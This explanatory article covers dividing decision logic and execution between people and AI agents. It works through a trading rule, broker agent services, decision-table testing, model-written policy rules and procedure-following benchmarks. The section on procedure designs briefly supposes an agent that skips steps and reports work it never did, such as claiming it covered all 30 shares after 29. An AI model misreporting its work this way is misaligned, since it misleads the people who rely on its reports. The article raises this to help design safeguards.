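# Dividing decision logic and execution between humans and AI agents in defined processes

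## The parts of a defined process and who holds them

A defined process is a task whose steps, inputs and permitted outcomes are written down in advance. A pharmacy filling a prescription follows one, and so does an investor who buys shares under a fixed rule. Organisations usually keep the instructions for a recurring task in a standard operating procedure (SOP). A defined process contains decision logic, the rules that turn the facts of a case into a choice of action, and execution, the work of carrying out the chosen steps, such as fetching data, filling in forms or placing orders. Companies and private investors now hand part of this work to AI agents, language models that use software tools to take several steps towards a goal. One way to divide the work is to leave the decision logic with a person and give the execution to the agent.

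A working process involves five jobs, so dividing it only into decision logic and execution is too coarse. The jobs are writing the decision logic, testing it before it is used on a real case, executing it, monitoring the run, and recording what happened. The logic can be written in prose, in program code or as a decision table, in which each row states conditions and the outcome that follows from them. A person can write and test the logic while an agent does the rest, but an agent may also draft a rule that a person then tests, or the software around the agent may keep the record. Having an agent monitor its own execution is a weak arrangement, because an agent that places a wrong order after misreading something may repeat the misreading in its report. Testing is the job most likely to be skipped, since a process will run without it.

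### A trading rule

Suppose a trader has $200,000 of capital and a written rule. The trader buys a share when its 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average. Each trade may lose at most 0.5% of capital if the share falls to the stop price, where the trader sells to limit the loss. No order may exceed $50,000. The trader opens no position after "material adverse news".

All of this except the news clause is arithmetic. For the averages, a program takes the mean of the last 50 closing prices and the mean of the last 200, then checks whether the shorter average stood at or below the longer one yesterday and stands above it today. The loss limit comes to $1,000, which is 0.5% of $200,000. If the trader buys at price P and sets the stop at price S, each share can lose P − S, and the largest permitted order is

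shares = the smaller of 1,000 / (P − S) and 50,000 / P, rounded down.

With a purchase price of $100 and a stop at $95, the loss limit allows 200 shares and the order cap allows 500, so the trader buys 200 for $20,000. With the stop at $99 the loss limit would allow 1,000 shares, the cap still allows 500, and the trader buys 500. The cap takes over whenever the stop lies less than 2% below the purchase price. Anyone who starts from the same prices gets the same number. (The clause limits the loss at the stop price only. A share that opens far below its stop after a bad night can lose more.)

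No such formula exists for "material adverse news". A profit warning surely qualifies, but sensible traders would disagree about whether a lawsuit for an unstated sum or the sudden departure of a finance director does. The clause also doesn't specify which news sources count or for how long an item counts. Applying it is a judgement step, which means no explicit rule can fix the outcome in advance.

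### Four stages of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces today's autonomy levels back to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Such a scale assigns one level to the whole system, and more automation always means less human control. It fits the trader badly, because a machine might compute the averages alone while the trader reads every headline, and no single level describes both.

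*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the trading example, gathering means downloading prices and news, and analysis means computing the averages and interpreting the news. The trader or the software then chooses whether to buy and how many shares, and carrying out that choice means sending the order. A trader could automate the first two stages completely, let software propose the purchase, and still enter the order by hand. Another trader could choose every share personally and automate only the sending of the order.

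They also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a trader who stops placing orders now has to monitor the system that places them.

All four stages happen within a single run, after the logic has been written and tested. Red Hat, a software company, describes a person who sets the parameters and then steps back as "before the loop", as opposed to in it, on it as a monitor, or behind it as an auditor. How much this person controls depends on how complete the rule is. If the rule is complete, the choosing stage only applies existing logic, so a machine can take it over without gaining any discretion. If the rule has a gap, as the news clause does, whoever or whatever runs the choosing stage fills the gap.

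### What an AI agent is, and why its output varies

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it instructions and a list of tools, such as one that returns past prices and one that places an order. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes that the task is done. The model only produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions. At brokers, most connections between models and tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. According to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, a broker can offer its trading tools once through MCP and accept whichever model a client prefers.

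Definitions differ on how independent an agent has to be. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, describes agents as pursuing goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". Taken literally, that would exclude any agent that follows a trader's written rule. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that agents were not historically required to pursue goals independently and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. This broader usage is more useful for defined processes because it leaves open how much the agent may decide.

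A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A program that computes two averages is deterministic, but a language model ordinarily is not, because the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can have the software always take the likeliest fragment instead, but small differences can remain. Servers that handle many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied fragments ranks first.

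An early difference between runs can lead to others, because each thing the model writes depends on what it has already written. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of repeating its previous choice at each of ten steps, the whole run will repeat only about 82% of the time. Many of the differences will be harmless changes of wording, but some will alter an order.

Live trading provides some loose evidence. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports on public contests in which leading models traded with real money. Most lost money and traded too much, and their decisions differed widely on the same instructions. The contests compared different models, so they do not show how much a single model varies from run to run. But they suggest that plain-language instructions leave many decisions to the model, and that a client who switches models may in effect switch strategies.

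For the trader, the sensible response is to put the arithmetic into an ordinary program that the agent calls as a tool. The program then calculates the averages and the share count the same way every time. The agent can still fail to call the program or give it the wrong share, and its reading of the news can still vary.

### Three arrangements

In an execution-only arrangement, the agent applies rules that leave it nothing to decide. For example, one of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions for connected agents, in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, is to close any stock position that falls 15% below what the client paid. An ordinary program could do the same, and brokers offered automatic stop orders long before they offered agents. For a rule this simple, it is hard to see what an agent adds apart from inconsistency in how it is applied. The agent has an advantage in longer procedures,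 where somebody must turn a plain-language instruction into several orders, cope with a data source whose layout has changed, or explain afterwards why nothing happened.

The trader's full rule fits this arrangement only if the agent passes the news clause back to the trader, which requires it to notice when the clause applies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that take actions involving subjective judgement only when the user calls for them, and lists as an open question how such an agent can reliably detect that a judgement is needed. An agent that misses a relevant headline will buy without asking the trader, and so decide the clause by default.

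Under bounded judgement, the agent makes some decisions itself, within limits set by a person. It might read the day's news about a company and answer "adverse", "not adverse" or "refer to the trader", with every other clause fixed. FINRA's list of agent types includes a similar category, process automation agents, which Ruppert describes as making decisions "within defined parameters". The limits can be tight or loose. In the news example, if the agent wrongly clears a share, the trader loses about $1,000 at the stop price, or more if the bad news makes the price jump past it. In another of Interactive Brokers' samples, the agent manages a list of the top ten AI-theme stocks and refreshes it weekly. The instruction fixes the list's length and timetable but leaves most of the decision to the agent, which must pick the ten companies from a very large field.

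The third arrangement is a combined run, in which the agent analyses, decides and executes without a break. The broker Robinhood (2026) advertised this arrangement when it opened its platform to agents. A long-term investor's agent could examine a portfolio for concentration, identify where the investor held too much or too little, and rebalance it. FINRA's category of trade execution agents, which generate strategies as well as execute transactions, also fits this arrangement. The client supplies a goal, and the process doesn't need a written rule for turning that goal into an order. The agent works out the decision logic during the run, so nobody can test that logic beforehand. Testing the whole agent on many past cases can still measure how it tends to behave, but not reveal which rule it will use next time.

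A single product can support more than one arrangement. Robinhood's announcement also describes an active trader who tests a strategy on past market data (a backtest) and then deploys it. The strategy buys shares after unusual falls and sells them when they recover. Here the rule existed before the first order, so the agent's part is much closer to execution only.

How much an agent decides is separate from how much supervision it receives, and the two call for different safeguards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts them. An agent that applies the moving-average clause while the trader sleeps has no discretion, even though its user is only an observer. If an agent invents a strategy and asks permission before each order, its user is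 an approver, but the agent has a great deal of discretion.

### Agents at brokers in 2026

Brokers began connecting AI agents to customer accounts in 2026. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested 14 brokers and found that by 2 November seven ran their own MCP connection to live accounts, all launched that year. TradeStation was first, in January, and told customers in *MCP Brings AI to Brokerage Accounts* (2026) that they could link an account to Anthropic's Claude model and place trades through it. Robinhood let customers connect their own agents in May and announced a built-in agent for non-technical users in September. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, estimated the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and reported that more than 150,000 of them had already opened accounts for agents. That is about one in 200,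 and Inskip found the built-in agent still rolling out in November, so access had spread much further than use.

Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* pointed out in mid-2026 that the firms disagree about the last stage. IG Australia let the model see positions and market sentiment but did not let it trade. Interactive Brokers let it draft orders, and in October added an optional service, Autonomous Trading, in which the agent submits orders itself from a separately funded part of the account. The table below compares the services across the four stages, with gathering and analysis in one column.

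| Service | Gathering and analysis | Choice of trade | Submission of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG Australia | Agent | Client | Client |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Agent | Agent proposes, client decides | Client |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Agent | Agent, on the client's criteria | Agent |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | Agent | Client approves a strategy once | Agent |
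| Robinhood, customers' own agents | Agent | Client or agent, depending on the instruction | Agent, unless the client switches approvals on |

Other brokers keep agents out. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reported in late October that Charles Schwab was blocking agents that tried to log in on clients' behalf. According to Inskip, Schwab plans its own connection that would let an AI tool check balances and do research but not move money. Fidelity and three other brokers in the comparison offer no public interface that an agent could use.

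Where agents may trade, the broker decides who submits the order and largely leaves the client to write and test the rule. Interactive Brokers comes closest to asking for a test. Before an agent may trade alone there, the client must have approved at least ten of the agent's draft trades over two weeks. Inskip regards these trades as a built-in trial run, and they do test the connection and the agent's handling of orders, but they may not test the client's rule at all. In any one share, the 50-day average may go a year or more without rising above the 200-day average, so a trader could qualify with ten unrelated purchases before the rule had produced a single order.

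## Writing decision logic that can be tested

When the trader's rule is written in prose, a reader cannot easily tell whether its clauses cover every situation, or what should happen when two of them apply at once. A decision table makes both problems visible. Programmers have used such tables since the 1960s, and the main standard for them today is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) describes the Dutch government's environmental permit portal, which uses DMN tables to tell citizens whether they need a permit for something like a wind turbine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions two rule languages that serve other purposes: Cedar, which expresses who may access what, and Catala, in which the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law.

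### Decision tables

A DMN table has columns for inputs and outcomes, and each row is a rule. An input cell holds a condition, such as a value, a list of values or a range, and a dash accepts anything. A row matches a case when all its conditions hold. The trader's rule might look like this, with P for the purchase price and S for the stop price:

| Row | Average crosses today | News | Stop distance | Outcome |
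|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | – | No order |
| 2 | Yes | Adverse | – | No order |
| 3 | Yes | Unclear | – | Refer to the trader |
| 4 | Yes | Not adverse | 2% or more | Buy 1,000 / (P − S) shares |
| 5 | Yes | Not adverse | Above 0%, below 2% | Buy 50,000 / P shares |

The stop distance is (P − S) / P, the fall from the purchase price to the stop as a share of the purchase price. The trader has to compute it before consulting the table because a cell in DMN's simple condition language can compare an input only with fixed values, so it can't compare P with S. The entry for the news column is also settled beforehand, in a judgement step. Rows 4 and 5 divide at 2% (1,000 / 50,000), where the binding limit changes from the loss limit to the order cap.

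Each table also has a hit policy, which determines what happens when several rows match. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) defines the policies exactly. "Unique", the default, allows at most one row to match any case. "Any" allows several matches if they all lead to the same outcome. "Priority" applies the matching row with the highest rank, and "first" applies the one nearest the top. "Collect" applies every matching row and combines the results, which suits a bill made up of several fees.

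Suppose the trader writes "2% or less" in row 5 by mistake. A stop at exactly 2% then matches both row 4 and row 5. With a purchase at $100 and a stop at $98, both rows give 500 shares, so the overlap breaks the "unique" policy but is harmless under "any". A mistake under "first" can be more dangerous. If the top row triggers a purchase on every crossing, whatever the news, the row that prevents buying on adverse news never takes effect, and the trader buys straight after a profit warning. Calvanese and colleagues call a row overridden in this way masked, and consider any table that contains one incorrect.

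### Gaps and overlaps

A table is complete if every possible combination of inputs matches at least one row. It is consistent if no combination leads to conflicting outcomes. "Unique" guarantees consistency by forbidding overlapping rows, while "any" requires only that overlapping rows agree. Software can check both properties by examining the table, without running any cases.

Calvanese and colleagues use geometry to find overlaps and gaps in decision tables. In a table with two numerical inputs, each rule covers a rectangle. With three inputs it covers a box, and with more it covers a higher-dimensional box. Categories also work if each is given its own interval on the axis. Two rules overlap where their boxes intersect, and a gap is any region that no box covers. Their sample table has four rules based on an applicant's annual income and the size of the loan. Two of the rules overlap where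 income and loan size are both between 500 and 1,000, and no rule covers an applicant with an income of 200 who wants to borrow 2,000.

To find overlaps, their algorithm moves a line along the income axis, stopping wherever a rectangle begins or ends, and keeps a list of the rectangles the line is crossing. Each time one of them ends, the algorithm repeats the sweep along the loan axis for the rectangles on the list. Any that also coincide there overlap. To find gaps, the algorithm checks each strip between neighbouring stops and records the loan sizes that no rectangle in the strip covers. For tables with more columns, it repeats the procedure one column at a time.

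The method works on tables far larger than any trader would write. Calvanese and colleagues built nine tables of roughly 500 to 1,500 rows from records of real loans, then deliberately damaged a tenth of the rows. On the largest table, which had seven columns, their program took about 18 seconds to find the gaps and 31 seconds to find the overlaps on a single processor core. It also kept the list of overlaps short enough to be useful. For one table it reported 812 sets of overlapping rules, while their reconstruction of a commercial editor's method reported 23,115, largely because it listed the same overlaps repeatedly.

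The check reveals a gap in the trader's table. Rows 4 and 5 cover every stop distance above zero, but no row covers a distance of zero or less. A distance of zero means the stop equals the purchase price, so the formula 1,000 / (P − S) divides by zero. A negative distance means somebody has typed a stop above the purchase price. The remedy is a sixth row, "zero or less", whose outcome is to reject the order and alert the trader.

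However, the check covers only conditions, so it cannot detect an outcome that makes no sense. If the trader had written "below 2%" in row 5, without the lower bound, the table would have passed as complete, and a stop at the purchase price would have led to an order for 500 shares. The check also passes a table whose only row accepts every input and has the whole formula as its outcome, even though that table still divides by zero.

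### Boundary and regression tests

Tests cover what the static checks cannot. A test is a case together with the outcome that its writer expects, worked out without the help of the program under test. Boundary tests use values at a threshold and just to either side of it, because a programmer who writes "more than" for "at least" gets every other case right. For a purchase at $100, the trader might write these seven:

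| Stop | Stop distance | Expected result | Result of a likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96.00 | 4% | 250 shares | 500, if the program applies only the cap |
| $97.99 | 2.01% | 497 shares | 498, if it rounds to the nearest share |
| $98.00 | 2% | 500 shares | No match, if neither row includes 2% |
| $98.01 | 1.99% | 500 shares | 502, if it ignores the cap |
| $99.00 | 1% | 500 shares | 1,000, if it ignores the cap |
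| $100.00 | 0% | Reject | Division by zero |
| $101.00 | −1% | Reject | Minus 1,000 shares |

With the stop at $96, each share can lose $4, so the $1,000 loss limit allows 250 shares, worth $25,000. With the stop at $99, the loss limit would allow 1,000 shares, but they would cost $100,000, which exceeds the cap. With the stop at $97.99, rounding up to 498 shares would break the loss limit, because they could lose $1,000.98.

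The last two cases fail in different ways. Division by zero usually halts a program, so somebody notices. With the stop at $101, the original formula runs without an error. It takes the smaller of −1,000 and 500 and returns an order for −1,000 shares, which badly written software might send to the broker as a sale.

The crossing needs boundary tests as well. If the two averages were equal yesterday and the 50-day average is a cent higher today, the rule counts that as a crossing. A company that joined the exchange 120 trading days ago has no 200-day average, and a program that averages the 120 available prices instead will produce a signal the trader never defined.

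Once the tests exist, the trader can keep them and run the whole set again after every change. Programmers call this regression testing. Suppose the trader raises the cap from $50,000 to $60,000. Two of the expected results change: 502 shares at $98.01, where the loss limit now binds, and 600 shares at $99. The trader edits the figure in row 5 and runs the tests. At $98.01 the table returns 600 shares, which could lose $1,194. The 2% threshold depended on the old cap and should have fallen to about 1.67%. The edited table is still complete and consistent, so neither static check would have found the mistake. (The original formula, which always takes the smaller number, doesn't have this weakness. The table acquired it by storing the same fact in two places.)

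Passing all these tests shows that the rule does what the trader intended in the cases tried, but not that the strategy is sound. A program can calculate the size of every order correctly while the strategy loses money on most of them. Checking whether buying on a crossing has ever been profitable requires a backtest, which has its own pitfalls.

### Translating a settled policy with a language model

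A trader can write six rows by hand, but a set of tax forms has well over a thousand cells, and the people who know a company's policies often cannot program. Organisations have therefore begun to let a language model write the first draft of the rules. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-owned tourism business in China with more than 1,000 active pricing policies. Developers used to spend about 20 minutes turning each new policy into rules. Now a model drafts a tree of conditions with a price at the end of each branch, and a manager with no programming knowledge reviews and publishes it in about a minute.

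This works only if someone has settled the policy first. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives "check eligibility for a refund" as an instruction that a model may interpret differently each time. A coded condition such as "memory use above 90%" has one meaning. Given a vague instruction, a model will still write a precise rule, but it will have chosen the threshold itself. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous wording in policy documents can lead to incomplete or wrong rules.

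Translating a policy into a program can produce more accurate decisions than having a model read the policy afresh for each case. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on United States tax returns. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of 2025 returns entirely right when it worked out each one directly, or 66% with access to web search. The program it wrote in a single pass from the forms and their instructions got 95% right. The program also gives the same answer every time, and a person can inspect it.

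Other models did much worse at the same translation. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 55% of returns right, and those written by GPT-5.5 got only 17.5%. Much of the difficulty is that the cells of a tax form depend on one another. Claude Fable 5.1's programs filled in 94% of individual cells correctly, but one wrong cell early in a chain can make all the later ones wrong. GPT-6's first draft got every return right on the 2024 forms.

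The Dutch permit tables were harder. Graus had GPT-5.1 draft each table from the legal text behind it and the inputs and outputs of the official version, then ran the drafts on 13,080 combinations of inputs. On average, the drafts gave the official answer for only 51% to 53% of the combinations. Graus made five drafts of each table, changing only the worked example in the prompt, and the results varied a great deal. In the best of the five, a third of the 58 tables that could be run matched the official one completely. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, and Graus had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so current models would probably do better. The test was also severe because it gave rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

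Graus found that a draft's structural similarity to the official table is a poor guide to whether it gives the same results. One draft, on wind turbine noise, closely resembled the official table in structure but agreed with it on 30% of inputs. Another, on alarm installations, had two decision steps where the official version had nine, but agreed on every input because the extra steps only passed values along. Fixing the inputs and outputs in advance raised the structural similarity of the model's drafts by 37% for one type of table and 54% for the other. A person should therefore name the columns before a model fills in the rows.

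Rules with more conditions seem to be harder to translate. *Reparo* (2026) tested this indirectly, using model-written rules about who may access which parts of a software system. These rules agreed with independent test cases 98% to 99.6% of the time in the language OpenFGA, 82% to 86.5% in Cedar and 76% to 80% in Rego. Agreement was lower in the languages whose decisions depend on more conditions.

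### Typical translation errors

Some errors in decision logic stop the program from running, but others are easy to miss. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with a model from January 2024 in which one translation called a function that did not exist, so the program would not run. Three others ran and looked plausible but were wrong, and the researchers noticed only while writing up the work. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that makes a plausible wrong rule no easier to spot.

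One wrong connecting word can change the outcome of an encoded rule. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of European Union law, including one on unfair contract terms. The provision covers terms that the customer did not individually negotiate. A term qualifies if the seller drafted it in advance or cannot prove that the two sides negotiated it. One model, Kimi K2.5, joined the two conditions with "and", so a gym manager who improvises a harsh clause and has no proof of any negotiation would escape the rule.

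In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that a model may also misapply tax brackets by charging a person's top rate on their whole income. In their example, the first $11,600 of income is taxed at 10% and the next portion at 12%. Someone with an income of $20,000 owes $1,160 plus $1,008, or $2,168. The faulty program charges 12% on the full $20,000 and gets $2,400.

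Models also tend to leave out the rule for invalid input, the same gap as in the trader's table. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) shows a model-written function for splitting a sum of money among several people. It divides correctly, but for zero people it returns an empty list when it should raise an error. In another example, a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit never checks that the lower limit is actually lower. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026), which analyses 86,726 failures of model-written code, also repeatedly found missing boundary checks and arithmetic faults. That count covers only programs that crashed or would not compile, so it leaves out wrong answers.

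Asking a model to write the tests as well does not solve this. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports that model-written tests covered about 93% of the true-or-false values they should have tried, because those values are visible in the code. When the code didn't show which values to test, coverage fell to 39% for empty inputs, 35% for missing inputs and 24% for negative numbers. A model testing the trader's program might well try stops at $96 and $99 but not $101.

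### Catching the errors

Human-written test cases can expose many of these errors and help to repair them. Han and colleagues ran each model's tax program on a small set of human-written returns and compared every cell with the expected value. When a cell was wrong, the model rewrote the function behind it, and they repeated the test. They then scored the repaired program on returns written by accountants and not used in the repairs. For the 2025 forms, the share of correct returns rose from 17.5% to 95% for GPT-5.5's program and from 95% to 100% for GPT-6's.

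Repairs can also make a program worse. In a looser variant, the model received the program's results and could revise it freely. On the 2024 forms, this lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 92% to 76.5%. Even a program with a perfect score could contain undetected errors, because the accountants' returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take).

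A proof can cover every input. Han and colleagues chose 50 cells at random from Claude Opus 5.5's program and used an AI coding tool to compare each with a reference version, either by proving that the two always give the same result or by finding an input for which they differ. The tool proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Six of the differences were due to mistakes by Claude Opus 5.5. The seventh was due to an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions allow $200,000.

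Often no trusted reference exists, so Vernie and Grabmair compare several translations with one another. They turn each translation into a formula of true-or-false conditions. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then lists every combination of values for which two translations give different results. Another model writes up a selection of these as short stories for a lawyer to judge, which is how the issue with the "and" in the contract rule was found. About half of the comparable pairs differed on at least one combination.

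Some disagreements revealed that a policy was less settled than it looked. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. No test can resolve that, so a person has to decide. The method also misses errors that the translations share. Two of the models misread the contract provision in the same way, so comparing them with each other could not have revealed the mistake.

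Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues test programs without a reference by checking relations between cases. For example, a higher income should never mean less tax, which they can check without knowing the right tax. The faulty program that charges 12% on everything passes that test, so they also compare how fast the tax grows. The tax should rise by $100 between incomes of $10,000 and $11,000, and by $120 between $12,000 and $13,000, but the faulty program adds $120 both times. The trader could similarly test that moving the stop closer to the purchase price, without reaching it, never reduces the number of shares.

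Solvers can also extend the consistency check beyond a single table. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a solver that determines whether a set of encoded financial statutes can all hold at once. If they cannot, the encoding contains a contradiction. Passing the check does not show that the encoding is correct, because a mistranslation of the statutes can also be consistent.

Before a pricing tree goes live, Zhang and colleagues use software to check that it has all its parts, that no price is negative and that no two rules conflict for the same customers and dates. A person corrects any tree that fails. In operation, a model decides which branch fits each order, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. They report no fatal numeric errors in 2,598 priced items, but they count an error as fatal only if the units, the sum or the source of the price is invalid. The model still chose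 a branch with the wrong unit price for about 15% of items. Most of those cases involved garbled text in screenshots of orders, or discounts that depend on evidence the order doesn't include, such as a military ID, which even a well-written tree cannot supply.

### Whose reading the tests contain

For the trader's own rule, the trader decides what the right answer is. A tax office or refund desk applies rules that somebody else wrote, so the person who writes the tests can misread the policy in the same way as the translator. Bae (2026) measured how much this matters in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized companies, and whether a company qualifies depends on its revenue, grace periods and transitional clauses. Bae wrote a program for the rule by hand, had four models write their own, and compared the results with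 10,901 statements in which listed companies had disclosed their status for a given year.

When the prompt included the relevant provisions, programs written by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Bae's program in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89%, about as often as Bae's own program did. The models would therefore have scored nearly perfectly on a test suite built from Bae's reading, even though one case in nine contradicted the companies' statements. Including the provisions raised agreement with Bae's program by 5 percentage points and agreement with the companies' statements by 2.4 points, so how useful the legal text appeared also depended on the standard used.

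The statements are sometimes wrong too, because companies assess themselves. When Bae examined a sample of the disagreements, most seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned the company, and few from a misreading of the law. But the records helped with one clause that has two defensible readings. Where the two readings led to different answers, the companies had followed Bae's reading in 130 of 189 cases.

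Bae also had to discard a first round of results because the models had worked in a folder containing the evaluation files, whose names appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model given no legal text named the correct revenue ceiling every time, compared with 60% of the time when it was isolated from those files. Anyone who uses a model to translate a policy should therefore keep some of the test cases where the model cannot access them.

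A company that automates its refund policy can test the new decision table on last year's refunds, which were decided without the table. Someone who did not write the table can then review every mismatch. Some mismatches will come from errors in the table, some from mistakes by staff, and others from an exception that staff had applied for years without anyone writing it down.

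## How the agent receives the procedure and how faithfully it follows it

A decision table covers only one point in a process. The agent also needs instructions on which data to fetch beforehand, when to consult the table and what to do with the result. Suppose the trader applies the rule to 30 shares every evening. For each share, the agent or other software must fetch the prices and compute the averages. If there is no crossing, it moves on to the next share. Otherwise, it must read the news, consult the table, and draft an order or refer the case to the trader. The trader can supply this procedure as one document, as steps that a server releases one at a time, or as a program that runs the steps and calls the model only for particular subtasks.

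### Three designs

The simplest design puts the whole procedure in the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start. The model then chooses every step itself until it writes a final answer. Because it has the full text, it can look ahead and sometimes work around a badly ordered instruction. But nothing prevents it from skipping the news check, or from stopping after 29 shares and reporting that it covered all 30.

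A step server gives the model one instruction at a time, such as "fetch the last 200 closing prices for this share". The model carries out the instruction and reports the result in a fixed form before the server releases the next one. The run produces an answer and a record of every step. The model cannot jump ahead, but because it cannot see later instructions, it may make a choice that one of them would have corrected. If the server accepts the model's own report that a step is complete, the model can still report a step it never carried out.

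In the third design, an ordinary program controls the order of steps. It loops over the 30 shares, fetches the prices and computes the averages without the model. When a share has crossed, the program sends the model that company's headlines with an instruction to reply "adverse", "not adverse" or "unclear". It checks that the reply is one of the three, then follows the matching branch. The loop covers every share, but the program can't handle situations its author didn't foresee, and the format check doesn't catch a mistaken "not adverse".

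| Design | What the model receives | What chooses the next step | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure in the prompt | The full text and all the tools | The model | An answer and whatever tool calls the model made | Skipped, repeated or invented steps |
| Step server | One instruction at a time | The server, in a fixed order | An answer and a report on each step | Wrong choices where a decision depends on later steps |
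| Program in control | One bounded question at a time | The program, from coded conditions | A result from the program, with the model's replies inside it | Cases that the program's author did not foresee |

### The arithmetic of reliability

If a run has n necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. A run of twenty steps at 99% each therefore succeeds about 82% of the time. To reach 95%, each step would have to succeed 99.74% of the time. An operator can also reach about 95% with the same model by giving it fewer steps. If a program handles fifteen of the twenty steps without error, the model completes the other five correctly in about 95% of runs.

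The formula is only a rough guide. An agent may notice a failed step and repeat it, which makes the true figure higher. But the text the model must read grows with every tool call, and the true figure is lower if this makes later steps less reliable.

An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a 0.8⁸ chance, or about 17%, of succeeding in all of eight. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k runs, averaged over the tasks. It came into use with τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for customer service. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the same agent and eight runs exceeds 99.99%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but a trader whose agent places real orders every evening needs pass^k, because every run takes effect.

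To estimate pass^k for one task, a tester runs the agent several times, counts the successes, and divides the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 2, the estimate is 28/45, or 62%. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

The 17% figure assumes that every task is equally hard, and it is the lowest value that an 80% average allows. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time at the other half also averages 80%, but its pass^8 is about 51%, the average of 100% and 1.7% (0.6⁸). If it instead always succeeds at four tasks in five and always fails at the fifth, its pass^8 is 80%. Raising a probability to the eighth power shrinks middling values far more than values near 1, so for the same average, pass^8 is higher when tasks vary in difficulty.

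Agents with the same average failure rate can therefore need different supervision. If an agent always fails on companies that have recently split their shares, the trader can discover this in testing and process those companies by hand. If it fails at random on a fifth of all runs, the trader can't safely leave any group of shares to it.

### Benchmarks with the whole procedure in the prompt

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,411 tasks from 12 business domains, including patient registration, dangerous goods and checks on business customers. Experts wrote the procedures, a model generated the tools and test data, and the experts checked both. The tools return prepared answers, so every agent faces identical conditions. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had the highest average success rate, at 72.4%. The later Claude 4.5 Opus reached 68.3%, so a newer model does not always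 follow procedures better. The highest success rate for each procedure ranged from 100% for patient registration to just under 60% for checks on business customers.

The rest of the prompt also affects how well an agent carries out a procedure. Nandi and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a video-labelling procedure that needs six tools. It succeeded in 37% of tasks when it had only those six, and in 20.8% when they added 20 irrelevant tools.

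*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, tests customer-service agents on over 900 cases in seven domains. Each rule is written in prose for the agent and in code for a program that determines the correct outcome. One rule, for example, is that a person booking a driving test must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described this method for an earlier version of the benchmark. To pass, the agent must break no rule, leave the database in the correct final state, and make the required checks before acting. An agent that correctly guesses that a customer is eligible, without checking, therefore fails.

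Many strong models of early 2025 passed only 30% to 50% of the SOPBench cases. Scores are higher on the banking tasks alone, but newer models show no clear advance over the best older ones. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran 125 of the banking tasks with the official prose rules in the prompt. They had first removed nine tasks that no earlier system had passed, at least two of which had faulty simulators. Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% of the 125 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4%. By their recalculation, GPT-4o and two other older models had each passed 82.4% of the same tasks in the official tests, under somewhat different conditions.

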